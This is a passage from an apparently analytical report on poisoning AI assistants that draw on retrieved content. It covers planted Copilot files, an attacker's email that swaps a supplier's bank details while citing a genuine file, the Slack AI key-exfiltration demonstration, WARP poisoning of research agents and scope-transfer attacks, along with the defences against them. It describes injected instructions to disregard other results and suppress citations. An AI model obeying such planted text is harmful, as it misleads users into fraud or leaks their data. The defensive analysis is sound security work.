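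These results are all delays, each given as a single figure with no indication of how much it varied. The paper gives no success rates, so we cannot tell how often the attack failed or whether Copilot kept giving the false answer once it had started. The results show that the attack could work within minutes, but they cannot be compared with the 62% or 88% from the laboratory studies.

The shortest delays are also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that Copilot's semantic index adds new files from shared SharePoint sites once a day but immediately updates files it already holds. A June 2024 reply in the forum thread *Copilot Semantic Index Data Refresh* (2023) quotes the same rule, so the rule predates the paper. Copilot also uses Microsoft's ordinary keyword search, which may have found the planted files sooner. If Eve had to wait a day, the delay would make little difference for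 a quarterly sales figure.

### Deleted files and revoked permissions

An index holds a copy of each document as it was at the last update. When somebody deletes or edits the original, the assistant can go on using the old copy until the index catches up. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long this lasted, both for answers in the chat window and for new documents that Copilot wrote on request:

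| Change to the original | Old content still in chat answers | Old content still in new documents |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the planted file | 42 seconds | Never |
| Editing out the false information | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Deleting a genuine file | 164 seconds | Never |
| Editing out genuine information | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |

Genuine content lingered roughly two and a half to four times as long as planted content, and the paper does not explain why. For both kinds of content, deleting the whole file cleared the old content sooner than editing the file did.

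The researchers present this lag as a way for Eve to cover her tracks. She deletes the report, Bob still gets the false account, and the link beneath it leads to an error page. In the printed example, the answer names Alice as the author, although the label on the dead link names Eve. The attack would be awkward to time, because Bob would have to ask his question within 42 seconds of the deletion. Eve can get nearly the same result without relying on the lag if she leaves the file in place until Bob has his answer and deletes it before he clicks on the link.

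The lag is more serious for confidentiality. Suppose a manager shares a salary file with the wrong group, notices, and withdraws access before anyone opens it. Without an assistant, that would keep the salaries private, but an assistant's index may already have copied the file along with the mistaken permission, and an employee could still get the salaries in an answer.

The same thing in symbols: if the index is δ seconds behind, a search at time t uses

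C(u, t − δ),

the set of chunks that user u was allowed to read δ seconds earlier. Permission trimming can be flawless and still enforce an access list that no longer applies. The experiments measured δ for deletions and edits. They did not measure it for withdrawn permissions, so the 164 seconds is only a rough guide to how long the manager's mistake would last.

Connectors copy content from other systems, such as Jira or Salesforce, into Microsoft's index. Microsoft warns that changes to permissions on this content may take up to 24 hours to reach Copilot. These changes arrive only when the connector rereads the whole source, so an administrator who cannot wait has to start that process manually. Microsoft's roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) gives July 2026 as the general release date for more frequent permission updates.

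A system can avoid stale permissions by fetching files live. In its guidance on connecting other companies' AI applications to its services, Microsoft distinguishes connectors that query files on demand, checking permissions at each request, from those that copy data into the other company's index. However, RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that keeping an index fully synchronised with its documents takes more computing power and slows down answers.

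If a company discovers Eve's report, withdrawing her write access will therefore stop her from adding more files but won't remove the report. The company also has to delete it or revoke read access to it, and then wait for the index to reflect the change.

### False answers saved as new documents

Deleting Eve's report, even quickly, doesn't remove the false account if Bob has already used the answer. Suppose he pastes it into a plan for closing the Whoville business and shares the plan with other directors. The plan carries his name, and he chooses its readers, some of whom could never have opened Eve's report. If Eve then deletes her file, Bob's plan stays in the index, but the planted file is no longer there to find. Every individual access is legitimate, as in MITRE's example.

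The copy is weaker than the original in one respect, because Bob would paste in the account of falling sales but probably not Eve's instruction to ignore other documents, which never appeared in his answer. A director who later asks about Whoville might therefore see both versions, as Bob did after Eve's first attempt. But the disagreement would now be between a regional manager's memo and her superior's plan, and nothing would link it to Eve. If other people had also reused the figures, several copies could appear in the top-k and seem to confirm one another. The answer would cite Bob's plan accurately, and Bob would sincerely believe what he had written.

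RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe the whole chain but tested only parts of it. They report that the deletion attack worked after the attack that suppressed other documents. They did not measure how often employees save Copilot's answers, or how far a false figure spreads after someone saves it. Copilot could not write a new document from a deleted file, which prevents one automatic way of spreading the figure, but people can still paste the text into documents themselves.

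Microsoft describes a related problem in the memory of AI assistants. In its example, a finance director clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog, and a hidden instruction makes the assistant recommend a particular cloud provider weeks later. Microsoft also reports numerous real attempts of this kind. The planted text persists in one user's assistant, whereas a document saved to a shared drive can mislead everyone with access to it.

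Correcting the effects of Eve's false report would mean finding every document based on it. Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot could have serious vulnerabilities after researchers reveal data leak issues*, suggested that internal knowledge bases should record where their data came from and whether somebody approved it. Such a record would help if Bob's plan cited Eve's file, but if she had suppressed the citation, Bob would have had no source to record.

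### Microsoft's response and later evidence

The team presented ConfusedPilot at the DEF CON security conference in August 2024. Mandy (2024) writes in *ConfusedPilot*, an article for Symmetry Systems, that Microsoft then initiated contact with the researchers. Microsoft did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Montalbano's report for the news site Dark Reading, *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems*. Microsoft appears to have made no public statement about the attack, and no retest appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether Eve's line would still work.

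Copilot has defences against such lines. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) cites Microsoft as saying that the product respects each user's permissions, filters content and uses classifiers to detect injected instructions. If a classifier caught Eve's line, Bob would be better off because he would see both reports, as in her first attempt. This assumes that Bob could read Alice's memo and that Copilot retrieved it. If Eve's file were the only one available to him, it could mislead him without an injected instruction.

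Such defences were not reliable in 2025. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack in which Copilot followed instructions in an outsider's email and leaked internal data. The attack did not use a shared file or try to falsify an answer, so it does not show whether an employee could still replace a sales figure.

The published measurements cover one product in one year. The *ConfusedPilot* project page claims that the problem also occurs in systems using Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models, and Mandy says it affects all major RAG implementations, but neither provides figures. Symmetry also has a commercial interest, because the article recommends the kind of security tool that the company sells. Even so, a weakness in this one product would matter to many organisations. According to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), nearly 70% of Fortune 500 companies and more than a million companies worldwide use Microsoft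 365 Copilot.

The project page mainly blames companies for setting up access control and data security improperly, which doesn't fit its own scenario very well, because nobody in Whoville has a permission that looks like a mistake. Farrah Gamboa of the security company Netwrix, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, recommended giving each user just enough access to do their job. Eve's job probably includes writing reports and sharing them with her managers, so this rule would leave her with all the access she needed for the attack.

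David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro made a more relevant suggestion to The Stack, which was to use a closed repository where ordinary users cannot freely add instructions for the model. Mandy's list of remedies likewise begins with limits on who may upload or change the data that the assistant uses. For Whoville, this could mean that Copilot answers sales questions only from a folder that Alice and the other regional managers can write to. Eve could still save and share her report, but Copilot would not use it as evidence.

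SharePoint already has a crude version of this control. Administrators can exclude a whole site from Copilot's organisation-wide index, a setting that Microsoft recommends only for sensitive material such as payroll data. A company could also use it to exclude sites where any employee can add files, but Copilot's index would then lose the useful files on those sites too.

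## An outsider's email that changes a supplier's bank details

Eve could plant her report because she worked for the company and could save files where Copilot would find them. An outsider can reach the same assistant by sending an email. Zenity, a company that sells security tools for AI agents, demonstrated this against Microsoft 365 Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. In the demonstration, an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and Copilot gives her the attacker's and cites a genuine company file. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records the demonstration as case AML.CS0026.

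### What the employee sees

According to MITRE ATLAS, Zenity's researchers first found that Copilot indexes every email a user receives, even those she never opens. They then got Copilot to reveal the layout of its prompt. Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages* reports that a retrieved email appears there with a label marking it as an email, the sender's name and address, the time of receipt and excerpts from the text. Knowing the layout, the researchers could write text that imitated it.

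Their email had two parts. The first looked like an excerpt from a document about a supplier called TechCorp Solutions. It repeated the question the employee would ask and gave the attacker's bank account as the answer, much as PoisonedRAG builds its planted texts. The second part contained instructions for Copilot to use only this email, disregard all other results and cite its source in a fixed format. The researchers had refined these instructions by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot.

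In a preview for TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*, Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, also hid the malicious instructions from the recipient by putting them in the underlying code of a harmless-looking message. The employee sees an ordinary email, if she looks at it at all, and sees no sign of Copilot indexing it.

Later, she has to pay TechCorp and asks Copilot for the company's bank details. The retriever fetches the email, and the model treats the attacker's text as an excerpt from a real document and follows the instructions. She sees only an answer with an account number and a reference to a genuine file. If she copies the number into a transfer, she may not notice the problem until TechCorp asks about the missing payment. The email stays in the index, so the same thing can happen the next time she asks.

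In ordinary invoice fraud, the criminal pretends to be the supplier and writes directly to the employee, who can check the sender's address and question the change of account. Here Copilot gives her the account number without the message it came from. The model had the sender's address in its prompt but did not treat the message as suspect. Similarly, Bargury (2024) reports in *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, the slides for the Black Hat talk, that Copilot read messages from other organisations in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, and did not distinguish them from internal ones.

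The slides state that the attack works only if the attacker can guess the question. A question about bank details is easy to guess because the employee has to name the supplier and has few other ways to phrase the request. The stress test of retrieval showed that the attacker's wording need not match the question exactly. The attacker must still know, or guess, which suppliers the company pays and who pays them.

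### Why correct access lists did not help

The email belongs to the employee and only she may read it, so permission trimming correctly keeps it in her candidate set C(u). The supplier's file is also in the set because she needs it for her work. An auditor would find no mistake in either document's access list.

The failure was in the permission to add text to C(u). In Whoville, Eve had that permission because the company had given her write access to a shared drive, whereas anyone who knows an email address can add text to the inbox. This was tolerable when a message had no effect until a person read and judged it. Once Copilot indexes the inbox, anyone who can email its owner can also supply evidence for the answers Copilot gives her, and nobody at the company has to approve the message first.

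The laboratory experiments assumed that the planted document was already in the corpus. That assumption is nearly true for email, since a message only has to get past the spam filter. Bargury told TechTarget that companies had tools to catch malware in email but no equivalent for malicious prompts.

Email also lets the attacker target one person. Anyone who could open Eve's file might have received the false account, including Alice, who would have recognised it as false. An email to one payments clerk enters only that clerk's corpus. If she asks a colleague to check the number, the colleague's Copilot searches a different inbox and finds the genuine details. The attacker can also send each member of the payments team a separate email about a different supplier, with almost no extra effort.

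Planted text can spread between inboxes if the assistant writes replies. MITRE ATLAS also records Morris II, a 2024 experiment by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi with an email assistant that used RAG. They emailed it instructions to copy both the instructions and private data into its replies. Each reply could then poison the recipient's assistant. The bank-details email did not copy itself.

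A rule that Copilot take bank details only from supplier records that the finance department maintains would have protected the payments clerk, because the wording of an outsider's email would then not matter. Tighter reading permissions would not have helped her.

Such a rule would also cover an email that contains no instructions. According to *Retrieval Content Crafting*, an entry in the related catalogue MITRE D3FEND, an email can contain text written for retrieval without a prompt injection. If the company already had TechCorp's bank details on file, Copilot might then show both account numbers, as it showed Bob both versions of the sales figures after Eve's first attempt. Two account numbers for one supplier should worry a clerk. But if TechCorp is a new supplier with no details on file, the false number is the only one Copilot can find.

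### A genuine file under a false number

In Whoville, one of Eve's instructions made Copilot leave out the citation, and its absence might have made a careful reader suspicious. Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* describes its email demonstration as changing the banking information while keeping the original file references, which makes the altered answer more persuasive. This is false attribution, meaning that an answer cites a document that does not support it.

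This is possible because two separate programs produce the citation. The model writes the answer and puts a numbered marker where a reference belongs. The Copilot application then turns the marker into a link with a title. Bargury's slides show that the information behind the link goes only to the application, not to the model. An attacker who gets the model to print a particular number therefore controls which document appears under the answer. The ATLAS record does not explain why the number in Zenity's email led to the genuine file, but the file was probably first in the search results.

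Suppose the model attaches marker i to a claim a, and the application displays document dᵢ. The citation is sound only if a follows from the text of dᵢ. Access control doesn't test this. It establishes only that the employee may open dᵢ. These are the results of three possible checks on the answer, depending on which document it cites:

| Check | Answer cites the genuine supplier file | Answer cites the attacker's email |
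|---|---|---|
| May the employee open the cited document? | Pass | Pass |
| Does the cited document contain this account number? | **Fail** | Pass |
| Is its author an approved source of bank details? | Pass | **Fail** |

The second check catches false attribution. It is simple for an account number, because a program can search the cited file for the exact digits without a language model. The program must fetch the file from storage rather than use the text in the prompt, where the attacker's words are disguised as an excerpt from a document. A second model that read the same prompt might also follow the hidden instructions.

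The employee can do the same check by opening the file and comparing the numbers. Bargury concedes in the slides that references make the attack detectable, then jokes that of course we all check them every time. The employee has less reason to check when the file name is familiar.

If Copilot had cited the email, the second check would have passed, because the email contains the account number. Only the third check would have shown that the number was wrong. A payments team can also stop the fraud without changing Copilot by phoning the supplier on a number it already has before using new bank details.

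### A staged attack with no known victim

Zenity, which sells protection against attacks of this kind, wrote the email, chose the question and acted as the victim. It did not publish how many attempts failed or how often the final version worked. Zenity claims in its slides that an attacker who can guess the question can "fully control Copilot behavior", but a few recordings of successful attacks show only that the attack was possible in August 2024, after an unknown amount of tuning.

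The ATLAS record adds useful detail, but it is not independent confirmation. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* presents the case as a result of the company's collaboration with MITRE. The article describes a victim who "unknowingly transfers funds to the attacker's account". ATLAS, however, classes the case as an exercise, a category it keeps separate from real incidents, and describes the financial loss as something that could follow if the victim made the transfer.

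None of these accounts documents a confirmed fraud of this kind. Lazzaro's (2024) Fortune article, *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, likewise described Bargury's attacks as proofs of concept, not as evidence that hackers were using Copilot this way. The lack of a known victim is only weak evidence that there has been none, because a company that paid the wrong account would probably record the loss as invoice fraud and might never learn that the account number came from an assistant.

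Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a similar, more recent case. Attackers who have taken over a chief executive's mailbox use Copilot to find a pending transfer of $247,500. They then use it to draft an email, in the executive's style, asking the finance team to change the recipient's account. This too was a simulation, according to ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* (2026). The attack works differently, because Copilot helps the attackers search and write but does not give anybody a false answer.

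### The same route, used to steal data

Attacks by email were still possible in 2025. EchoLeak, the attack mentioned earlier in which an outsider's email led Copilot to leak internal data, became public that June as vulnerability CVE-2025-32711. According to servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)*, it scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May or June.

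According to Bargury's slides, an attack on Copilot needs a way in, control over its instructions, and either a way to get data out or some other way to cause harm. EchoLeak and the bank-details attack share the first two, but only EchoLeak had to get confidential data out of the company. In the bank-details attack, the employee sends the money herself. Blocking the route EchoLeak used to get data out would therefore not stop false answers, but preventing Copilot from following instructions in emails would hinder both attacks.

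Researchers have continued to find ways to steal data through assistants. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a Copilot flaw that exposed emails and login codes after one click. Another case in the ATLAS catalogue, AML.CS0066, uses an email with hidden instructions to collect the contents of a mailbox connected to ChatGPT, so attacks by email are not limited to Microsoft's products. Neither case measures how often an assistant repeats a planted falsehood.

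### What Microsoft changed

In August 2024, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response said that the company was working with Bargury on the problems he had found, as Lazzaro reports. Ferreira, in *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*, reproduces a roadmap entry from April 2025 that scheduled new controls for that June. (XPIA, or cross-prompt injection attack, is Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection.)

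A more direct remedy is a Microsoft setting that stops Copilot from using email from outside the organisation. According to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), the preview began in June 2026, and general release, postponed from January, should follow in June 2027. The setting is off unless an administrator turns it on. Copilot then cannot cite or summarise external messages or base answers on them, though people can still read them as usual. The setting restricts sources rather than readers, and it would have kept Copilot from using Zenity's email whatever its wording.

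Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the setting with a message from Google. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could not find it. The setting also covers messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so a company doesn't have to track down planted emails already in its inboxes.

The block also stops Copilot from using any honest message from customers, suppliers and partners. Office 365 IT Pros suggests applying it only to likely targets, such as executives. Bargury's example suggests that the payments team is a likely target too, although its members may be the people who most need help with supplier emails. The block treats related companies as outsiders, even if they have linked their Microsoft systems to form one multi-tenant organisation.

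Nobody appears to have published a retest of the bank-details demonstration by late 2026. The nearest evidence is a test by the security company Permiso, in which text added to an email made Copilot include convincing false security alerts in its summaries. The result varied between Outlook, Teams and Copilot's own pane. The user in that test asked for a summary of the malicious email itself, so the test does not show whether Copilot would still retrieve such an email when asked about a supplier. Zenity's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a product page, describes a later simulation called AgentFlayer, again a vendor's own demonstration, in which a Teams message or an infected document manipulated Copilot's responses.

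Microsoft's notice about the new setting covers only email. Zenity Labs' *A Summary of Zenity Research Published at BlackHat 2024* (2024) claims that a Teams message or a calendar invitation could take over Copilot just as an email could. Blocking external email would leave those routes open unless other controls cover them.

The block identifies outsiders by the domain of the sender's address. If an employee forwards the attacker's email to a colleague, the copy comes from an internal address and presumably gets past the block. The same applies to an email sent from a mailbox an attacker has taken over, such as the chief executive's in Barracuda's simulation. If the finance team ignored that email but left it in their inboxes, Copilot could still retrieve the false account number the next time someone asked where to send the payment.

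## Content that anyone can post: public channels, forums and web pages

Zenity's attacker had to email each victim. An attacker who uses a public channel, forum or wiki posts only once, and an assistant may then show the text to anyone who asks about its subject. The attacker can still target a particular question, though no longer a particular reader.

### A public channel with one member

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an August 2024 report by the security company PromptArmor, describes such an attack on Slack AI, the assistant built into the workplace chat service Slack. A company's staff share a Slack workspace, which has private channels for invited members and public channels for everyone in the workspace.

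In the demonstration, the victim keeps an API key (a password that lets one program use another) in a private channel that the attacker can't open. The attacker creates a public channel, invites nobody, and posts one message there. The message starts with the name of the service the key is for, followed by instructions for the assistant to reply with an error message and a link for logging in again, with the key inserted into the link's address. When the victim asks Slack AI for her key, it retrieves both her note and the attacker's message, and shows her the fake error. If she clicks the link, her browser sends the key to the attacker's server.

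She had never joined the attacker's channel, but Slack AI could still search it for her because any member of a workspace can search and read all its public channels. Slack explains in an engineering article that the assistant fetches messages using the access list of the person asking and never shows a result that ordinary search would not. In the notation used earlier, every public message is in C(u) for every member u. In practice, nobody else was likely to see the attacker's channel unless they searched for it.

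PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that members could search public channels even if they had not joined them, which it called "intended behavior." This was a reasonable description of search. Companies make channels public so that colleagues can find answers in them, and an assistant that searched only the channels a person had joined would miss many of those answers.

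But Slack's reply about who could read the attacker's message did not address PromptArmor's complaint, which was about what the message did once the model had read it. Slack also seems to have misunderstood the demonstration, because it claimed that the information the user asked for was in a public channel. In a blog post, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, Willison (2024) concluded that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem.

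Slack (2024) then announced that it had deployed a patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor published its report, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The announcement doesn't explain what the patch changed. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, the company did not directly confirm that it had fixed the problem PromptArmor described. Slack now says on a help page that it filters web addresses to prevent phishing and uses "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Either safeguard might have stopped the demonstration, but the page doesn't connect them with the 2024 patch.

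The search rule is still in place. Slack tells users that AI answers may draw on public channels and on the private channels and direct messages they belong to. *Using the Real-time Search API*, Slack's documentation for developers of other apps, states explicitly that workspace members can search a public channel without having joined it.

The harm in this demonstration was a data leak. The victim also got a false answer, which reported an error that had not occurred, but its purpose was to make her click. A second demonstration was ordinary phishing: when a user asked for a summary of a manager's messages, Slack AI showed a link to the attacker's site. PromptArmor did not test whether a false fact, such as a wrong figure for the Lisbon budget, would turn up in a sourced answer. The search rule would let a message containing one into the prompt, but it would probably appear alongside genuine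 messages, and the attacker would have to get the model to favor the false one, as Eve did.

Slack AI was a confused deputy here because it followed an instruction from someone who had no right to read the victim's key, and it used the victim's own access to do so.

Citations did not reliably reveal the source of the attack. In the first demonstration, the answer cited only the victim's private channel, and the attacker's message was not on the first page of search results. In the second, the citation led to the attacker's channel.

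All this required an account in the victim's workspace, a limit that Slack's announcement emphasised. On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began to use uploaded files. PromptArmor predicted that an outsider could hide an instruction in white text in a PDF and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack, but it had finished its tests before the change. SC Media asked Slack's owner, Salesforce, about this and got no answer.

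### Comments that steer research agents

On the open web, the attacker doesn't need an account with the victim's employer. Deep-research agents are assistants that break a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that on some topics the searches keep returning the same few pages, which makes each of them important, and that anyone can add text to those pages.

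The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using Google results and GPT-4o-mini. The topics included restaurants, dating apps, antivirus software and how to cancel a Comcast internet contract. The researchers chose topics where people value advice from other users and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

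Eight sites where users post the content, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. More than half of those pages were on Reddit. OmniThink, one of the agents, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

The attack, which the paper calls WARP, relies on this repetition. The attacker searches for a topic, notes which editable pages keep coming up, and adds a short recommendation to one of them. The researchers simulated the edit without posting anything. Their software added the text to the search results before the agent received them, and only if the agent's own search had returned the chosen page.

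In one test, researchers added 12 words recommending Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist, to the search excerpt of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. When asked for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Co-STORM listed Sol Azteca among the real ones as "highly recommended" and cited the thread. The citation was accurate, unlike the one in Zenity's demonstration.

The main experiment added about 13 words to the excerpt of one page per topic. Another experiment added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, using three pages per topic.

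| Agent | Excerpt: page retrieved | Excerpt: invented name in report | Full thread: page retrieved | Full thread: invented name in report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 36% | 19% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 76% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 62% | 18% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 38–51% for the excerpt test, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent retrieved the planted text. Across all runs, the invented name appeared in 22–37% of reports. Planting the text on three pages instead of one raised the share to 33–46%.

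The excerpt test assumes that the search engine would choose the attacker's sentence for its excerpt, which is typically about 25 words long. A comment far down a thread might never appear there. The full-thread test doesn't make this assumption, so it better indicates what an ordinary comment could do. In that test, planted text got the invented name into 18% to 31% of reports, even though it made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

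The results also depended on the subject of the planted text. When Co-STORM retrieved the planted excerpt, it named the invented brunch restaurant in 89% of reports but the invented cryptocurrency in only 30%. STORM never named the cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that a language model is less likely to accept an unknown currency than an unknown local business. In a later test with 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from Reddit posts, Co-STORM named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

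The excerpts with planted text scored as more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter for garbled text would not have helped and would have tended to discard ordinary posts instead.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov argue that their setting is more realistic than a fixed corpus. Studies of RAG poisoning usually assume that the attacker can add text to the corpus, although outsiders often can't write to a private or curated collection. Studies of how to get web content into AI answers tend to assume that the content will be retrieved. WARP uses pages open to everyone, and the experiments measured how often the agents found them. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the user will phrase the question or which searches the agent will run.

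The argument is convincing about write access but weaker about whether the text survives. A moderator may delete it, and a search engine may take time to index it. The researchers measured neither deletion nor indexing delay, and they still set P(admitted) to 1 in the formula from the laboratory studies. They also chose their target pages from the agents' own searches for the same questions. An attacker with only a search engine might choose less well, although anyone can download and run these agents.

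People are already trying something similar. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors have noticed a flood of promotional content from brands that want to appear in AI answers. The article connects the study with tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but the researchers did not attack any commercial agent, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. They could only count citations to the eight sites, which made up 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. There is therefore little sign that the same attack would work on OpenAI's agent, unless it relies on such pages without citing them.

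### True statements and the wrong rule

Sol Azteca doesn't exist, so a fact-checker could have caught the planted recommendation. *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents scope-transfer poisoning, an attack in which the planted documents are meant to be true. They contain correct facts and a genuine rule, and they state the rule's scope. The attack succeeds when the model applies the rule to a question outside that scope.

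In the paper's example, a user asks which licence covers most Android software. The correct answer is Apache 2.0, and a genuine document among the search results gives it. The attacker adds two more:

- The first explains that patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are an exception and come under a different licence, GPLv2. It limits this rule to the kernel patches.
- The second explains that Android adds its own patches to the Linux kernel, and that the whole platform runs on the result.

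Both documents are accurate, but the model now answers "GPLv2". If the user had asked about the licence for kernel patches, the same documents would have led to the right answer.

The paper defines the error in terms of scope. A rule r with scope σ(r) applies to a task T only if σ(r) covers the scope of T. Here σ(r) is the kernel patches, while the task concerns most Android software. The rule is relevant enough to retrieve because it is about Android, but it can't be used to decide the answer.

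To produce such documents in bulk, the researchers built LENS, a system of language-model agents. It plans which rule the model should misuse and how, then writes two or three documents, tests them on a stand-in model and revises them. Rules can come from public sources or from a service that the attacker legitimately runs, such as a website with its own way of classifying products. In the second case, the attacker can invent a rule and still describe it truthfully.

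The researchers tested LENS on 1,000 questions from each of four standard datasets, with three models writing answers from the top five documents. On average, 47% of the answers were the wrong ones the attacker wanted. The 31% of attempts in which LENS failed to produce usable documents count as failures in this average. PoisonedRAG, with one false document per question, reached 67% in the same test, so using false documents was still more effective.

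Human auditors checked 240 sets of planted documents and found that about a quarter broke the design's conditions on truth or scope. In a separate sample that counted only attacks meeting these conditions, the success rate was 36%, which is the fairer figure for an attack with true statements. It assumes an attacker who knows the exact question, the correct answer and the documents that the system normally retrieves.

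The most informative experiment paired each question outside the rule's scope with one inside it. With the same documents in the prompt, the models gave the attacker's answer to 71% of the questions outside the scope and the correct answer to 85% of those inside it. Irrelevant text of the same length produced the attacker's answer only 2% of the time. In 76% of the cases where a model had given the attacker's answer, it correctly said that the rule did not apply when the researchers asked it directly.

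Fan and colleagues turned this into a check. One call to the model lists the rules in the retrieved text and judges which apply, and a second writes the answer using only the ones that apply. This reduced the attack's success rate from 71% to 16%, but it required an extra call and lowered accuracy on legitimate questions by about three percentage points. In another test, attacks designed to get around the check raised the remaining success rate from 12% to 24%.

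The experiment starts with the planted documents already in the index, and the user has permission to read them, so permission trimming removes nothing. Stricter read permissions would be a poor remedy because a permission check depends on the user and the document, not the question. Hiding the two Android documents from a developer would prevent a wrong answer to one question and a right answer to another. Reviewing documents before they enter the index would also fail if the reviewer checked only whether they were true.

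### Choosing a question instead of a reader

The three attacks differ in what the attacker must be able to do and in how precisely it can pick a victim:

| Attack | Who can write the text | Whose assistant may retrieve it | How the attacker chooses victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Anyone who can post publicly in the workspace | Any colleague who asks a matching question | By naming a service, a project or a person |
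| Research agents | Anyone who can post on the site | Anyone whose agent finds the page | By topic |
| Scope transfer | Someone who has already got documents into the index | Anyone who can read them and asks the question | By one specific question |

Eve and Zenity's attacker could both target by permission, choosing the user u in TopK(q, C(u)) by deciding who received the text. When everyone can read the text, it is in C(u) for every user, so the attacker can choose only the question q and must target by topic or wording.

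An attacker can still target particular people through wording, because different people ask different questions. PromptArmor notes that an attacker could target an executive by naming their manager or a close subordinate in the planted message, since few other people would ask for a summary of that person's messages. On the web, one of the WARP tests concerned dating apps for divorced men over 50, a question that describes the people likely to ask it. Scope transfer is the most specific about the question but does not select who asks it.

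Bystanders also get the attacker's text, and some of them, like Alice, would recognise it as false. In a public channel, Eve would do better to target a question that only Bob asks, or one that nobody nearby can answer. A company promoting a useless supplement doesn't have this problem, because every extra reader is a potential customer.

If the false figure that misled Bob were in a public channel, Carol's assistant could retrieve it too, and the matching answers would look like confirmation to anyone checking. The problem would be easier to investigate, however, because any member of the workspace could reproduce it without Bob's permissions.

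Research agents are less predictable. They retrieved the planted excerpt in only 57% to 76% of runs. A second report on the same question may therefore omit the invented product, and the reader may mistake the product's appearance in the first report for a random error.

To target a topic, an attacker also needs a place to post content about it. In Slack, the attacker can create a channel. A WARP attacker needs an editable page that the agents already retrieve, and for some topics few such pages exist. Across the questions about weight-loss supplements, STORM retrieved only one editable page more than once, and Co-STORM and OmniThink retrieved none more than once. None of the three agents retrieved the planted excerpt for that topic.

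## Oversharing: how loose permissions widen a planted document's reach

Slack intentionally lets everyone in a workspace read its public channels. In a company's file store, however, far more people can often read a document than its owner intended. This oversharing can cause an answer to reveal a secret to someone who should not see it. It can also expose people to a planted document that the attacker could not otherwise have gotten to them.

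In the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan for her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional, but the real Copilot could use such a file if an employee's account had permission to open it. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view, so mistakes in those permissions can expose files they were not meant to see.

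### How permissions drift

Most oversharing starts as a convenience. According to Microsoft's guidance for SharePoint administrators, employees don't always check who can open a folder before saving a file there, and some would rather share with a large group than name individuals. A new file normally inherits its folder's access list, so anyone who can open the folder can also open a salary sheet saved there by mistake.

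Sharing a file with SharePoint's built-in group "Everyone except external users" opens it to the whole company, including people who join years later. A company-wide sharing link works for any employee who has it, and an "Anyone" link also works for outsiders. Few people remember to remove these links when a project ends.

Permission inheritance can also break. Syskit's *Governance handbook* explains that sharing one file more widely than the rest of its site gives that file its own access list. A site owner who checks only the site's settings will not see the exception, and it can last for years.

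These mistakes used to do less damage because an employee had to go looking for an overshared file. Bargury told Fortune that the designers of permission systems had relied on this "friction" to deter curious people. Copilot removes that friction by searching everything the employee has permission to read, including files she doesn't know exist.

### What companies have exposed

Bargury also told Fortune of "many cases" in which AI agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access to it. He gave no number and named no company, and Zenity sells tools for monitoring such agents. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot, but it also gives no figure.

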